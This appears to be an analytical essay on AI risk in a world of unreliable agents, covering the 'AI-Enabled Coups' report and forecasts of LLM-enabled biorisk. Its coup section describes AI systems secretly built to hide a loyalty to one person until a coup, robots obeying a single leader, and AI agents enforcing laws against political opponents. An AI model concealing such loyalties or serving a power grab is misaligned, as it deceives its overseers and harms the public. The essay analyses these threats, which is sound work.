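In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, a response to the "normal technology" view, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) doubts that past technologies are a good guide. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Thompson objects that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee. Claude Mythos Preview supports this, since Anthropic had not trained it specifically to write exploits. Narrow abilities can therefore surprise institutions even while agents remain unreliable.

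Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, and want society's ability to withstand attacks and failures to become central to AI safety. Their proposal is close to a policy for a world where AI agents stay unreliable, though they also expect AI to keep improving quickly.

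### Seizing power with and without dependable AI

Most writing on AI misuse concerns terrorists and criminals, but a small group that used AI to seize a country would also be misusing it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies could do this. Even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order or expose it. AI could remove that check if it replaced them.

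The report describes three ways this could happen. An institution might openly make its AI systems loyal to its leader. Someone might secretly build systems that appear to serve the public but work for one person. Or a few people might keep the most powerful AI for themselves and use it for weapons design, strategy and hacking. Davidson and colleagues are writing about AI that surpasses top human experts in such fields, and they say all three dangers depend on systems far more advanced than those of 2025.

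*AI-enabled coups*, a post by one of the report's authors introducing it, calls the risk comparable in importance to AI takeover and more neglected, and describes the two threats as closely analogous. They are less alike if agents stay unreliable, because people planning a coup can do the steps that AI does badly, though how much this helps them depends on the method.

| Method | Does it need dependable AI? |
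|---|---|
| Robots replace soldiers and obey one leader | Yes; they would have to work under fire and against people trying to stop them |
| AI systems hide a secret loyalty until the coup | Yes; one slip during years of use could expose it |
| A company secretly designs and builds its own army | Yes, unless it hires people who might talk |
| Plotters hack the military's robots | Less for finding flaws, but the military must already rely on autonomous weapons |
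| AI systems replace officials | Mostly, though a few loyal people could supervise routine work |
| A government watches its citizens and prosecutes opponents selectively | No, if people check the results or the government doesn't mind mistakes |
| A leader uses AI for propaganda, legal loopholes and political strategy | No; advisers can discard bad suggestions |

A coup doesn't always require a large force. Davidson and colleagues mention that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and that ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. A small number of robots might be enough. But a force that small can succeed only if the rest of the army stays out, often because the plotters seem certain to win. Robots that broke down or shot at one another in public would destroy that impression.

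Surveillance can work despite far more errors. Suppose 10,000 of a country's 50 million adults actively oppose the government, and an AI system that reads everyone's messages flags 90% of these opponents but also 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 509,000 people, fewer than 2% of them opponents. A fair court could not rely on such a system. But at ten minutes per case, just over 40 full-time clerks could check everyone flagged in a year, and a government that only wanted to frighten people could skip the checks.

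The clerks are still a safeguard, because any of them might refuse or talk to a journalist. But finding 40 loyal clerks is easier than finding the thousands of people a traditional secret police force needs to read that many messages. Davidson and colleagues similarly argue that a leader with cheap AI labour could take laws that governments rarely enforce for lack of staff and enforce them only against political opponents.

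Full replacement of officials is more doubtful. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi deny, in the subtitle of *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), that even artificial general intelligence promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy". *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* takes the danger more seriously, imagining AI tax agents that would never leak, blow the whistle or resign when a government told them to go after its opponents. Unreliable agents could do much of that work in bulk, but they would be less useful for decisions that could end up in court, as long as the courts remained independent.

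Unreliability may do more to shorten such a regime's rule than to stop it from taking power. Davidson and colleagues fear that a ruler could eventually replace even close allies with AI and stay in power indefinitely. A ruler with unreliable AI would still need people, who grow old, quarrel and change sides. But ordinary dictatorships have lasted for decades, and better surveillance would make organised resistance harder.

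### What forecasters have put numbers on

The most detailed forecast of a single cause is *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). In it, 46 experts in biosecurity or biology and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They answered first without assumptions about AI, then again for 13 possible AI abilities and several safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute's memo on the study gives these median estimates for the experts.

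| Assumed situation | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five expert teams on a virology troubleshooting test by early 2026 | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with protections against misuse of models and mandatory screening of orders for genetic material | 0.4% |

Over ten years, a constant annual risk of 0.3% would mean about a 3% chance of at least one such epidemic, and a constant annual risk of 1.5% would mean a 14% chance. The experts thought the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the extra risk from widespread virus-making ability. But the combination of measures that brought the estimate back near its starting point also required leading models to stay closed, and developers keep releasing open ones.

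This study comes closest to a forecast for a world of unreliable agents, because a model can do well on a troubleshooting test without being able to work alone. But the forecasters didn't have to assume that agents would stay unreliable. Someone who hears that AI matched top virologists by early 2026 may expect all kinds of AI, including agents, to be much better by 2028. The 1.5% therefore probably includes some risk from reliable agents, and the study can't show how much.

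Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports on a 2022 forecasting tournament in which generalist forecasters mostly gave lower estimates of biological catastrophe than specialists did. The exception was natural disease, for which the generalists' median was 1% and the specialists' was 0.85%. In the later study of AI, the two groups gave similar answers, so the higher estimates in that study didn't come only from specialists in biological weapons.

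A 2019 survey came closer to comparing misuse with misalignment. According to Samuel Martin, researchers divided the risk from AI among "other" and five named scenarios, which were a superintelligent AI, two other ways in which AI systems could go wrong, war, and misuse. Going by the medians, war, misuse and "other" together received about 40% of the probability, and "other" alone received about 20%. The respondents had little confidence in their answers, rating it at a median of two out of seven. The large share for "other" also suggests that the named scenarios left out much of what worried them.

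Franzen reports a more recent estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, that the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade is above 10%. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced models. Someone could hold either view because of misuse, misalignment or both, and we can't tell from either figure how much less worried people would be if agents stopped improving.

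Forecasters rarely ask about unreliable agents, for practical reasons. A forecast needs a condition that someone can check later, and nobody has agreed how often an agent must fail to count as unreliable. Each added condition multiplies the number of questions, and the biology study already had 13 abilities to cover. Agents have improved so quickly that many forecasters may consider the case too unlikely to be worth their time. And if agents did become reliable, nobody could score the forecasts that assumed they would stay unreliable.

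Many writers also imagine AI systems becoming good at everything at roughly the same time. Samuel Martin's scenarios assume transformative AI, and Davidson and colleagues assume AI that surpasses experts in many fields at once. These assumptions make it hard to isolate the risk that comes from narrow skill.

A better question would specify how reliable agents are and leave everything else open. For example, forecasters could assume that at the end of 2030 no agent can complete 80% of month-long, open-ended projects without help, and then estimate the chance that AI had contributed to an event that killed more than 100,000 people. They would give separate estimates for misuse, misalignment and accidents. If they also answered without that assumption, the difference would show how much of each risk they attribute to reliable agents.

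The answers would need a wide margin of error. The biology study surveyed participants between December 2024 and February 2025, according to Wish Pittsburgh, and most did not expect AI to match the best virology team until after 2030. SecureBio and the Forecasting Research Institute found that o3 had done so by April 2025. Cotra's forecast for time horizons in 2026 also proved too low within weeks.

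In the laboratory, by contrast, experts overestimated how many of Active Site's novices would complete the core tasks, and expected AI to help far more than it did. The 1.5% estimate depends on expert judgement about both AI test scores and laboratory work, because it links a test score that AI reached far sooner than expected to harm that people would have to carry out by hand. The trial suggests that this link is weaker than the experts thought, at least for novices using 2025 models. It provides little evidence about trained people using the models of late 2026.
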